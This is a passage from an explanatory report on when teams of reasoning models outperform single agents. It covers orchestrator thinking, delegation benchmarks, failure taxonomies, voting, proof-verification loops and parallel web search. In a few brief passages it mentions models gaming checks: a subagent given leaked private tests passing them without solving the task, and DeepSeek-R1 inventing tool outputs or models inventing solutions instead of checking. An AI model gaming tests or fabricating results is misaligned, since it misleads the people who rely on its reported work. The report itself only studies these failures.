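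Newer models have also become better at delegating. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes that model as significantly more dependable than its predecessor at starting and managing parallel subagents. But some models delegate too readily. Anthropic warns in its general guide that Claude Opus 4.6 may use subagents to explore code when a direct text search would be faster and sufficient. The guide includes a sample instruction that reserves subagents for parallel, isolated or independent work and has the model handle simple or sequential tasks itself.

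## Which parts of a multi-agent system benefit from a reasoning model?

The orchestrator seems to benefit most. In an experiment that turned thinking on separately in each part of a team, the orchestrator's thinking produced nearly all of the improvement, while the subagents' thinking added few correct answers and much delay. The experiment used small models from one family. Other tests from 2026 suggest that skill at delegating differs from general ability, and more reasoning does not reliably improve it.

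### Thinking in the orchestrator and in the subagents

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system from Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with thinking on or off. An orchestrator analyses the question and sends short tasks to three subagents, which search the web, write and run code, or read attached files. Each subagent replies in a single call and cannot contact the others. At each step, the orchestrator works from a structured memory rather than rereading the whole conversation. This memory contains the orchestrator's first analysis of the question and a brief record of each completed step.

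For comparison, a single agent used the same tools without subagents or structured memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in brackets. "8B" and "32B" are model sizes in billions of parameters. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| System | Thinking | GAIA (165) | GPQA Diamond (198) | AIME (60) | MuSiQue (200) | HLE (200) |
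|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B single agent | Off | 15.2 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| 8B single agent | On | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team | Off | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| 8B team | Subagents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| 8B team | Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 8B team | Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B single agent | On | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

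Across all 823 questions, thinking in the orchestrator alone added 75 correct answers, and thinking in the subagents alone added 11. When the orchestrator was already thinking, subagent thinking added 5. Żywot and colleagues call the benefits in subagents "limited or negative", but the largest fall in any score was two questions out of 200, on HLE. Subagent thinking had a clearer effect on time, raising the average per question from 7.9 to 14.0 seconds, while orchestrator thinking raised it only to 8.5.

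With a thinking orchestrator, the 8B team solved 38 GAIA tasks, the same number as the 32B single agent. Across the five benchmarks, the team answered 223 questions correctly and the single agent answered 227.

Żywot and colleagues report one score for each setup, with no repeated runs or error bars. The orchestrator's effect is probably too large to be chance. On GAIA it raised the score by 17 tasks, or 10.3 points, and if the two setups' results differed on 20% of the tasks, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. Subagent thinking raised the score further, from 23.0% to 24.8%, but that is only three tasks and could easily be chance, though a sample of this size cannot rule out a real benefit of several points.

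### Why the orchestrator matters more

A bad decision by the orchestrator can waste all the work that follows. One GAIA task asked what a character says in a video clip. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it found the line with one web search. Across GAIA, thinking cut tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per task, which made up for most of the time spent thinking.

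The subagents had less to think about because each received a narrow task and replied once. The orchestrator saw only a brief summary of the result, so a subagent's more careful reasoning could easily be lost in the summary. Subagent size also mattered little when the orchestrator was thinking. The team scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7B or 8B subagents and 23.6% with 32B ones. When the orchestrator did not think, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, respectively. Subagents that work for hours on their own part of a project might benefit more from thinking.

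A larger orchestrator did not clearly help. With thinking enabled for every agent, teams led by a 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6% on GAIA, below the all-8B team's 24.8%. The results therefore support enabling thinking in the orchestrator more strongly than they support the researchers' broader claim that the orchestrator's capacity drives performance.

The largest gains, on the AIME and GPQA Diamond, are also poor evidence about delegation. Once the orchestrator was thinking, it made no tool calls on the AIME and only 5 on GPQA Diamond, down from 72. The subagents had almost nothing to do, so it made no difference whether they thought. Yet the team scored well above the same 8B model thinking alone without tools (55.0% against 36.7% on the AIME, and 58.6% against 50.0% on GPQA Diamond). The structured memory seems to account for this, because without it the team scored 36.7%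 and 50.5%, almost exactly the solo scores. On these questions the memory contained little except the orchestrator's own analysis, so the benefit probably came from working through the problem twice.

This complicates the comparison of orchestration gains. On every benchmark, the team's gain over the 8B single agent with tools was larger when the orchestrator and the single agent were thinking than when they weren't. The difference was 10.6 points on GPQA Diamond, 15.0 on the AIME, 3.7 on GAIA and 0.5 on each of the other two. Li, Yu and colleagues found the opposite with openPangu, whose teams gained less when the model was thinking. But the two large differences come from the benchmarks where the subagents hardly worked, and the one on GAIA amounts to six tasks.

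*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) reports a second test of reasoning in subagents. It kept a small Qwen orchestrator fixed and ran subagents based on a much larger GPT model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Medium and high effort did no better than low effort, either for the team or for a single agent. However, the orchestrator had trained only with low-effort subagents, and responses exceeded the maximum context length more often at higher effort. The result may therefore reflect the orchestrator's training and the context limit more than the value of reasoning in subagents.

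A third experiment used the reasoning model as a critic. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) used a system in which an "actor" attempts a task and a "reflector" comments on the attempt before the next try. They paired three non-reasoning actors with six reflectors on three kinds of planning task, and concluded that the best combination is a non-reasoning actor with a reasoning reflector.

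Their scores support a narrower conclusion, since only one of the three reasoning models was a better reflector than the non-reasoning Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the three actors and three kinds of task, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest as reflector at 74.5%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 66.3% and 63.4%, compared with 66.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of actor mattered more than the choice of reflector. With R1 as reflector, average scores ranged from 58.6% when GPT-4o was the actor to 93.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 in both roles scored 98.8%. The actor writes the plan in these tasks, so the result fits the Qwen3 experiment, in which reasoning helped most in the component that did the planning.

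### Is a good reasoner a good delegator?

An orchestrator also has to work out what each subagent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33 commercial models with 110 scenarios. Each scenario describes 2 to 6 roles and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. The model has to give every role the fragments it needs and no others, once by listing the fragments for each role and once by writing the subagents' prompts.

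In one scenario, a theorist writes a document and a reviewer scores it. The reviewing instructions belong in the reviewer's prompt but not the theorist's. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, that helps the model writing the prompts but none of the subagents. An answer passes only if each subagent's prompt contains all the information that subagent needs and nothing extra.

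The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the ranking did not match the models' general strength. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0%, far ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong programming model, passed 13.9%, less than its predecessor Opus 4.7 (19.1%) and barely more than the very small Qwen3.5 9B (12.7%). Claude Fable 5 did better at 31.4%, which fits Anthropic's description of it as more dependable at managing subagents.

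The strict pass rule exaggerates some of these differences. When listing fragments, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same partial-credit score of 85.4%, but Opus passed 17.7% of the time and DeepSeek 37.3%. A single repeated behavior can also have a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the distractor to a subagent 99 times per 100 scenarios, while GPT-5.5 did so twice.

Some leaks would matter in practice. A programmer subagent that receives the private tests meant for its reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Other leaks would probably do little harm. Sun and colleagues scored the prompts without running any subagents on them, and wrote the reference answers themselves, so the pass rate does not measure how often a team would fail.

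They also varied reasoning effort on 30 scenarios. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% at low effort, 63.3% at medium and 53.3% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 0%, 16.7% and 6.7%. Each model passed three fewer scenarios at high effort than at medium, which may be chance, but there is no sign that more thinking steadily improves delegation. Three smaller models did no better when asked to note what each subagent needed before writing the prompts, but they passed so few scenarios (under 3%) that this is weak evidence.

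*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, July 2026) tested a different part of the job. The model receives a project already divided into tasks, with the dependencies between them listed. It assigns the tasks to agents and specifies which results they must send each other and in how much detail. A simulator with fixed rules then calculates the quality of the result, the time taken and the tokens used, and averages these into a score between 0 and 1. No subagents run, so differences in their skill cannot affect the score.

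GPT-5.5 led on projects with 10 tasks, GLM-5.1 with 20, Claude Opus 4.8 with 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 100. The leads were at most 0.010, so these changes in first place may mean little. The comparison with PerspectiveGap, which includes seven of the same models, is more informative.

| Model | PerspectiveGap pass rate | OrchBench, 20 tasks | OrchBench, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 0.737 | 0.558 |
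| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 0.704 | 0.547 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.9% | 0.679 | 0.485 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% | 0.586 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% | 0.743 | 0.573 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 0.731 | 0.544 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9.5% | 0.746 | 0.563 |

GLM-5.1 ranks last of the seven models on PerspectiveGap but first or second on OrchBench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.43 for projects with 20 tasks and −0.25 for projects with 100. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the benchmarks clearly do not measure the same skill. PerspectiveGap penalizes a model for telling a subagent too much or too little, whereas the main cause of poor quality in OrchBench is failing to pass on a result that another agent needs.

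In projects with 100 tasks, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini both used about 63 agents. Gemini left an average of 0.07 necessary handoffs out of its plans and had a quality score of 0.690, while Doubao left out 22.7 and had a score of 0.443. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty for missing handoffs, the gap in quality almost disappeared. The number of agents had practically no correlation with quality in projects of this size. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which declared 98% of the necessary handoffs in projects with 500 tasks, declared only 44% in projects with 1,000.

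Teams were also most useful when a single agent ran out of context space. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, the average team scored 0.302 higher on quality than a single agent. With 128,000 tokens, the lead was only 0.007, and teams still did better only on projects with 100 tasks.

OrchBench's simulator assumes, among other things, that a missing handoff halves the value of the result it should have carried. Its scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, but the comparison included only six models, and the correlation falls to 0.421 without Doubao. A more direct check used 20 real team tasks. Adding one handoff suggested by the simulator, where it found a useful one, raised the average score from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

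Neither benchmark compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, and both predate GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the models Vals AI tested in teams that build applications.

### How reasoning models fail as components

At some point, an agent has to stop thinking and look something up, run a program or wait for a result. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it doesn't, by running 19 models as single agents on SWE-bench Verified. Some agents kept planning without carrying out the plan, some issued several actions at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and others stopped early because they had predicted the outcome instead of checking it.

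Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each run for these behaviours from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the run had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and non-reasoning models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's introduction says "nearly three times". Models with higher ratings solved fewer problems, but the causation could run in either direction, since an agent that is already stuck may fall back on planning.

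"Overthinking" in this sense is different from using too many thinking tokens, and OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher overthinking rating at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4). The interface had a much larger effect. When o1 could issue tool calls in a built-in structured format instead of writing them out as text, its rating fell from 2.4 to 1.1, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. A poor connection between a reasoning model and its tools can therefore look like a flaw in the model's reasoning.

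The same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' results on calling tools with the right parameters, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.2% and GPT-4o 89.2%. They found that R1 tended to make up a tool's output when it had no real result. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 86.5%, so not all reasoning models have this problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got exactly the same score as R1, both with and without a reflector, which suggests that the software may have mishandled both models in the same way.

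These results date from early 2025, but orchestrators in the Qwen3 experiment failed in similar ways a year later. In one case, a thinking orchestrator decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another, it did a calculation incorrectly in its reasoning, while the orchestrator without thinking sent the problem to the coding subagent and got the right answer. When the orchestrator had a strong guess, it also sometimes searched for confirmation of the guess instead of for the answer.

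Other failures arise between agents. The standard classification is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It sorts failures into 14 types, based on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The types form three groups: faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop; breakdowns between agents; and missing or incorrect checks of the result. In an early version based on just over 200 runs, these groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not remove all of these failures.

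*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied MAST to newer agents. Its most relevant figures are for repeated steps (15.7% of failures) and incorrect verification (9.1%). Breakdowns between agents make up 32.3%. The five types listed under that heading add up to 19.1%, so the remaining 13.2% should belong to the sixth type, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Withholding information accounts for only 0.8%.

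MAST has no category for redoing delegated work. It could be counted as a repeated step or as ignoring another agent's input, so these figures do not show how common it is. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), which classifies failures among agents with private contexts, has a closer category called "delegation without integration", in which an agent delegates a task but does not use the result. A capable orchestrator may do this because it can often produce an answer itself. On the AIME, Żywot's thinking orchestrator did all the work alone before delegating anything, so no delegated work was wasted.

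An agent can also pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential forecasting team in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Reasoning models may make this harder to notice, because the next agent usually receives a polished answer without the thinking behind it or any doubts that came up. An orchestrator can reduce the risk by asking subagents to return their sources and test results with their conclusions.

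## When do several reasoning agents beat one?

Several reasoning agents help most on tasks slightly beyond what one agent can manage in one attempt, especially when they can check work or search for different things at the same time. These gains can be large but temporary. In 2025, a loop of solving and checking raised three models' scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad from below 40% to about 83%. A year later, Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on the new Olympiad problems without such a loop. But on a hard web-search test, a team of ten Opus 5 agents beat the best single agent by 3.1 points.

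### Repeated attempts and shared errors

The simplest thing a group adds is more attempts. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 0.6, and its attempts are independent. A majority of three is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A majority of five is right when five, four or three attempts are right:

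0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.683

Voting therefore adds 4.8 points with three attempts and 8.3 with five. A model that is right only 40% of the time would lose the same amounts, because the majority would usually be wrong.

Copies of one model are far from independent, since they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If the attempts agree on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, voting can help only on the second half, so the gain is half as large as it would be if they were independent on every question. Voting can also lower the overall score. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A vote among three raises its score on the easy half to 97.2% but lowers its score on the hard half to 21.6%, so the overall score falls from 60% to 59.4%.

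| Invented example | One attempt | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Attempts agree on half of the questions | 60.0% | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| Half easy questions, half hard ones | 60.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% |

These figures assume each question has only one wrong answer. When there are many, the wrong votes may split among them, and the right answer can win with much less than half of the votes. This helps voting more on tests such as the AIME, where the answer is a number, than on multiple-choice tests.

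Results in *MAS-Orchestra* fit this explanation. The study ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort and averaged each score over eight runs. Voting raised the score of a single chain of thought from 50.0% to 57.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 45.0% to 51.7% on the 2025 AIME. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, it added only 2.3 points. Debate did better than voting on all three tests, scoring 62.1% on the 2024 AIME, 57.5% on the 2025 AIME and 64.1% on GPQA.

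The same study concludes that even hard mathematics problems, such as those on the AIME, often gain little from coordination between agents. The study counts a whole debate as one subagent, so this conclusion is about combining several different subagents and does not contradict the 12-point gain from debate. Given this conclusion, the study's orchestrator could use at most one subagent on the AIME. It learned to choose mainly between debate and self-refinement, and the system scored 66.3% on the 2024 exam and 61.3% on the 2025 exam.

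Longer thinking probably would have helped more than any of these arrangements. In *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), gpt-oss-120b working alone at high effort scored 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over four attempts per question with no voting. The two studies may have allowed responses of different lengths, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

### Combining different models

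If copies of one model share their errors, an obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent can either propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and each new answer restarts the voting from zero. Once every agent has voted, the agent whose answer won reads the other answers and writes the final version.

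The researchers used GPQA Diamond, the instruction-following test IFEval, and MuSR, which asks for conclusions from stories such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| IFEval | 63.6% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 88.0% |
| MuSR | 62.8% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.3% |
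| Average | 64.9% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |

The team did not significantly beat the best single model on any benchmark. It led Gemini by three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond (p = 0.63), and it scored lower than both Gemini and GPT-5 on MuSR. The team is more useful to someone who does not know which model suits a task. Gemini was the best single model on two of the benchmarks but scored 22 points lower than the team on IFEval.

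Even models from four companies share many errors. In the runs on GPQA Diamond, none of the four agents had the right answer on 9 of the 198 questions, or about 4.5%. If the models' errors were independent, all four would be wrong together on only about 0.1% of questions, and a majority vote among the three strongest would score 94.2%. Some of the overlap may come from the discussion, since the agents could read each other's answers.

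At least one agent was right on the other 189 questions, or 95.5%, while the team scored 87.4%. Voting could not close most of that gap. The team got 25 questions wrong, and at least one agent had the right answer on 16 of them. Two or more agents had it on only 5 of those 16. On the other 11, a better system would have had to recognize that one agent was right and the other three were wrong. The 95.5% also includes lucky guesses. If four agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time.

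The agents judged one another poorly. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0% of the time when answers were anonymous and 88.4% of the time when names were visible. Showing names also increased the share of tied votes from 14.1% to 23.2%. When agents could see votes as they came in, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some agents said they supported an answer because it already had a majority.

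Discussion can correct a wrong answer or lead the team to reject a right one, as two astronomy questions show. On the first, Claude initially calculated that a quasar was 6 gigaparsecs away. After comparing this with other agents' answers of 6.1 and 8.95, it rechecked the calculation and changed its answer to 8, which was correct. The second question asked how many of six stars a certain instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, but the team chose Gemini's more detailed answer, which was three.

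### Checking a proof and repairing it

A group can use a lone correct answer, or improve a wrong one, if it has a reliable way of finding mistakes. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system around this idea for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which require full proofs. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, without web search or other tools. It has six steps:

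1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour first and tells the model to report partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, goes through the proof and writes a list of problems without trying to fix them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support.
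4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof, and the process returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to make it clearer.
6. The system accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one in which serious problems persist.

The solver and the verifier have separate prompts and exchange messages, though by Kim and colleagues' definition the system is still a single agent.

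With each of the three models, the system solved five of the six problems, missing only Problem 6, which is in combinatorics. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, though five out of six is 83.3%. Gemini's attempt at Problem 6 relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid had to lie on one side of certain uncovered squares, when a tile can extend across both sides.

Huang and Yang took their baseline from MathArena, where Balunović and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and judge a knockout tournament between them to pick the best. Human experts then graded the winning proof, and the grades were averaged over four repetitions. GPT-5 scored 38.1% and Gemini 31.6%. Balunović and colleagues report 11.9% for Grok 4, but Huang and Yang report 21.4%, perhaps from a different run.

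One judge looked at some of the proofs from before the tournament and roughly estimated that the models would have scored below 10% with a single pass and no tournament. The best of 32 scored 12% to 38%, and the loop scored 83%. Choosing among many drafts helps a lot, and repairing them seems to help even more.

Problem 2 supports this reading. In the baseline, GPT-5 and Gemini each wrote 32 proofs in each of four repetitions and still scored zero on it, but the loop produced a solution with all three models. Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints for its first solutions to Problems 1 and 2, such as a suggestion to use analytic geometry. When they later removed the hints, the system still found solutions but needed more computation.

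The size of the advantage is less certain because the comparison does not control for the number of attempts. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, without saying how many, whereas the baseline score averages the grades of four proofs, correct or not. Their main evidence is the proofs they published, while independent experts graded the baseline.

More thinking time is also part of the explanation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on its first draft. The second step gave it another 32,768, and Huang and Yang noticed clear improvements at that point, before any verification. They did not report how well a model would do if it kept extending its work without consulting the verifier.

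Requiring five clean reports makes sense if the verifier's mistakes vary from run to run. If it misses a fatal error 20% of the time and its misses are independent, a bad proof passes all five checks only once in about 3,000 tries. If it misses the same errors on every run, five checks are no better than one. The requirement also rejects some good proofs. A verifier that wrongly objects to a good proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often. If they are right, reasoning models had become much better at catching errors than ChatGPT was in the self-refinement tests of 2023.

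A second contest provides stronger evidence because Huang and Yang could not have used its problems to design their system. After they released their code, the MathArena team ran it with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place. The system thus recovered 87% of the points that Gemini alone lost. This comparison also does not control for the amount of computation.

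Checking may also work by keeping a model from giving up. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that a basic model, given an unsolved problem, tends either to dismiss it as too hard or to invent a solution. Other models can check its work and push it to continue, which the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describes as making the AI persist. The best score on the test, six or seven out of ten, went to a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it was stuck. The cost was significant, and because the council supplied extra computation as well as other points of view, the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

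By July 2026, a model could get a perfect score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without a checking loop. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the six problems of the 2026 IMO, with no tools and no harness, and had it write four independent proofs for each. Three AI judges accepted all 24. Human experts graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42. Each response was limited to 256,000 tokens, about eight times the thinking allowance that Gemini 2.5 Pro had used up. The problems differ from year to year, but no team could have beaten Opus 5's score, so it would now take harder mathematics to show that a checking loop helps.

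### Which task structures favour a team

*MAS-Orchestra* also includes a benchmark that varies the structure of a task while keeping its content simple. It consists mostly of generated arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. Researchers can make a problem harder in five ways:

- Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other.
- Horizon is the number of intermediate answers that the system has to carry forward and report.
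- Breadth is the largest number of earlier results that a single step has to combine.
- Parallel is the number of independent parts.
- Robustness is the number of parts that come with a false note, such as an incorrect answer to an earlier step.

*MAS-Orchestra* trained a small orchestrator, Qwen2.5 7B, to design a team for each problem, and compared the team with a single subagent of the same kind. When the subagents were also Qwen2.5 7B, teams did better on every structure except depth, where dividing one continuous line of reasoning doesn't help. With gpt-oss-120b as the subagent, the gains faded on depth, horizon, breadth and parallel. A strong enough model apparently handled even independent parts well by itself. The paper concludes that teams help most "at the edge of sub-agent competence".

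Only the robustness advantage remained. The single agent often accepted the false note, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A typical team gave the conflicting parts of the problem to different subagents and had a final agent compare their answers. This advantage persisted when the subagents used high reasoning effort and had much more room for context.

Training may account for much of this difference. The orchestrator was trained on 3,000 problems with false notes, so it could learn to warn its subagents about them, while the single agent received no training. A single agent with the same training, or just a prompt to distrust the notes, would make a fairer comparison. Still, the result suggests that teams could help by keeping misleading passages away from some subagents. Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged reasoning gave weaker evidence for a similar benefit.

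In this study, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b did worse as an orchestrator after training than Qwen2.5 7B, a non-reasoning model. It tended to solve the problem itself and then pass it to one simple subagent, even though the subagent was the stronger model. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 experiment of Żywot and colleagues, in which thinking helped the orchestrator most. But their orchestrator worked step by step and could answer questions itself, whereas the one in this study had to design the whole team in advance, without seeing any results. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5 7B also come from different companies and differ in more than reasoning.

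In the study's search tests, most of the team's gain over a single subagent without search came from the search tool. On HotpotQA, where questions require linking facts, one subagent scored 33.6% without the tool and 46.4% with it. The full system, which typically ran three or four searches in parallel and then combined the findings, scored 49.0%. On the harder BrowseComp+, the scores were 1.1%, 8.6% and 11.0%. The search tool therefore added about 13 points on HotpotQA and about 7.5 on BrowseComp+, while parallel searching added about 2.5 more on each. When the researchers put GPT-5 in charge of the team without special training, it scored only 25.9% on HotpotQA, below the single subagent that could not search.

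### Searching the web with ten agents

Larger models also gain from searching in parallel. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares single agents with two kinds of team on the web-search test BrowseComp. In the first, five or ten equal agents all see the question and can message each other, and one is responsible for the final answer. In the second, a lead agent creates subagents that keep working in the background and see only the lead's instructions.

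The ten-agent team scored highest on BrowseComp, with 93.6% compared with 90.5% for the best single agent, so it made about a third fewer errors. With 1,266 questions, the sampling error on this difference is at most about 2.2 points either way, however the two systems' errors overlap. The team with a lead and subagents scored 2.8 points higher than a single agent limited to 10 million tokens. Every kind of team did at least as well as the best single agent, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from picking the luckiest team.

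These baselines are well above the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues proposed, but teams still helped. Web search suits teams because agents can follow different leads without waiting for each other. It also produces more text than one context can hold. In Anthropic's standard single-agent runs on BrowseComp, the agent condensed its context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, and each time it could lose a detail that mattered later. A team can split the same material across separate contexts.

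The token budgets were closer to equal than in most such comparisons. Each team member had a limit of 1 million tokens, so ten members had the same combined limit as the largest single-agent run. Anthropic still found that costs rose with the number of agents, and the system card describes the teams as a way to get a given score sooner for more money. All these runs used an early configuration of the model, and Anthropic recommends using the results only to compare the systems with each other.

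### The same model and tools in a better harness

A team can also benefit from how its harness organizes the work. On OmniGAIA, whose questions combine text, images, audio and video, GPT-5 scored 53.9% as a single agent and 72.8% as the leader of a team with the same tools. This is one of the largest gains reported for a reasoning model. The scores are consistent with a set of 360 questions, which would mean the team answered about 68 more correctly, far too many for chance to explain.

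In *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a main agent works out which parts of a question depend on others, then sends all the ready parts to subagents at the same time. For each part it chooses a model and a set of tools, such as audio analysis or web search. The subagents return short summaries, and the main agent then either sends out another batch or answers. It can do this for up to ten rounds, and each subagent can take up to 30 steps.

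One question, for example, came with a recording and a picture. The recording gave the local time of the autumn equinox as 7:49 a.m. on September 23, and the picture showed the astronomical clock in Prague. One subagent extracted the time, another identified the city, and the main agent converted the time to 5:49 a.m. universal time. A single agent with the same tools could have taken these steps one after another. The team's advantage is presumably larger on questions with more evidence to track.

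This test controls for tools but leaves two other differences. Zhang and colleagues did not match the computation, and a main agent with ten rounds of parallel subagents can use a lot of it. The main agent can also assign parts of the task to models other than GPT-5, and is told to use cheap ones for simple jobs and more capable ones for hard jobs. The 18.9-point gain may therefore reflect more attempts and the skills of other models as well as better organization.

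A badly suited harness can lower a model's score by as much as a good one raises it. AOrchestra, an earlier system that also had GPT-5 in charge, scored 40.0%, 13.9 points below GPT-5 working alone. It also cost about two thirds more to run than Orchestra-o1. Zhang and colleagues attribute Orchestra-o1's advantage partly to parallel work and a better choice of tools. They also describe the tools in earlier open-source frameworks as incomplete, so some of AOrchestra's poor result may come from its tools rather than from how it organized the team.

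Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much smaller Qwen3 8B as the main agent. Without extra training, the harness raised its score from 12.5% to 26.3%.

| Main agent | Alone | In Orchestra-o1 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.9% | 72.8% | 18.9 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 26.3% | 13.8 | 16% |

GPT-5, the stronger model, had the larger absolute gain on both measures, contrary to the usual pattern, although Qwen's relative improvement was larger. One reason may be that OmniGAIA was still hard enough for GPT-5 to leave room for improvement, and GPT-5 was capable enough to use the subagents' findings. It is unclear from the published description whether the subagents ran on the same models in both cases. If they didn't, the comparison is less clean.

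Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a team of specialists obtains more information about the answer than a single agent that processes every medium itself. The proof assumes that the specialists extract at least as much from each source as the single agent would, and more from at least one. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the evidence has to come from the experiment. Still, the proof reflects a real difference from Tran and Kiela's tests without tools, because a subagent that listens to a recording can bring in facts that no other agent has.

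### Working faster

Even when a team gets no more answers right, it may finish sooner. Zhang and colleagues give a simple formula for one round of work. If the parts take times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and coordination takes *c*, the speed-up from doing them at the same time is

(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …) / (longest *t* + *c*)

Suppose a task has five parts that take 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 minutes. One agent needs 10 minutes and five agents need at least 4, so the team is at most 2.5 times as fast. It could be five times as fast only if all the parts took equally long and coordination took no time. Adding agents does not shorten the task once it takes only as long as its longest part.

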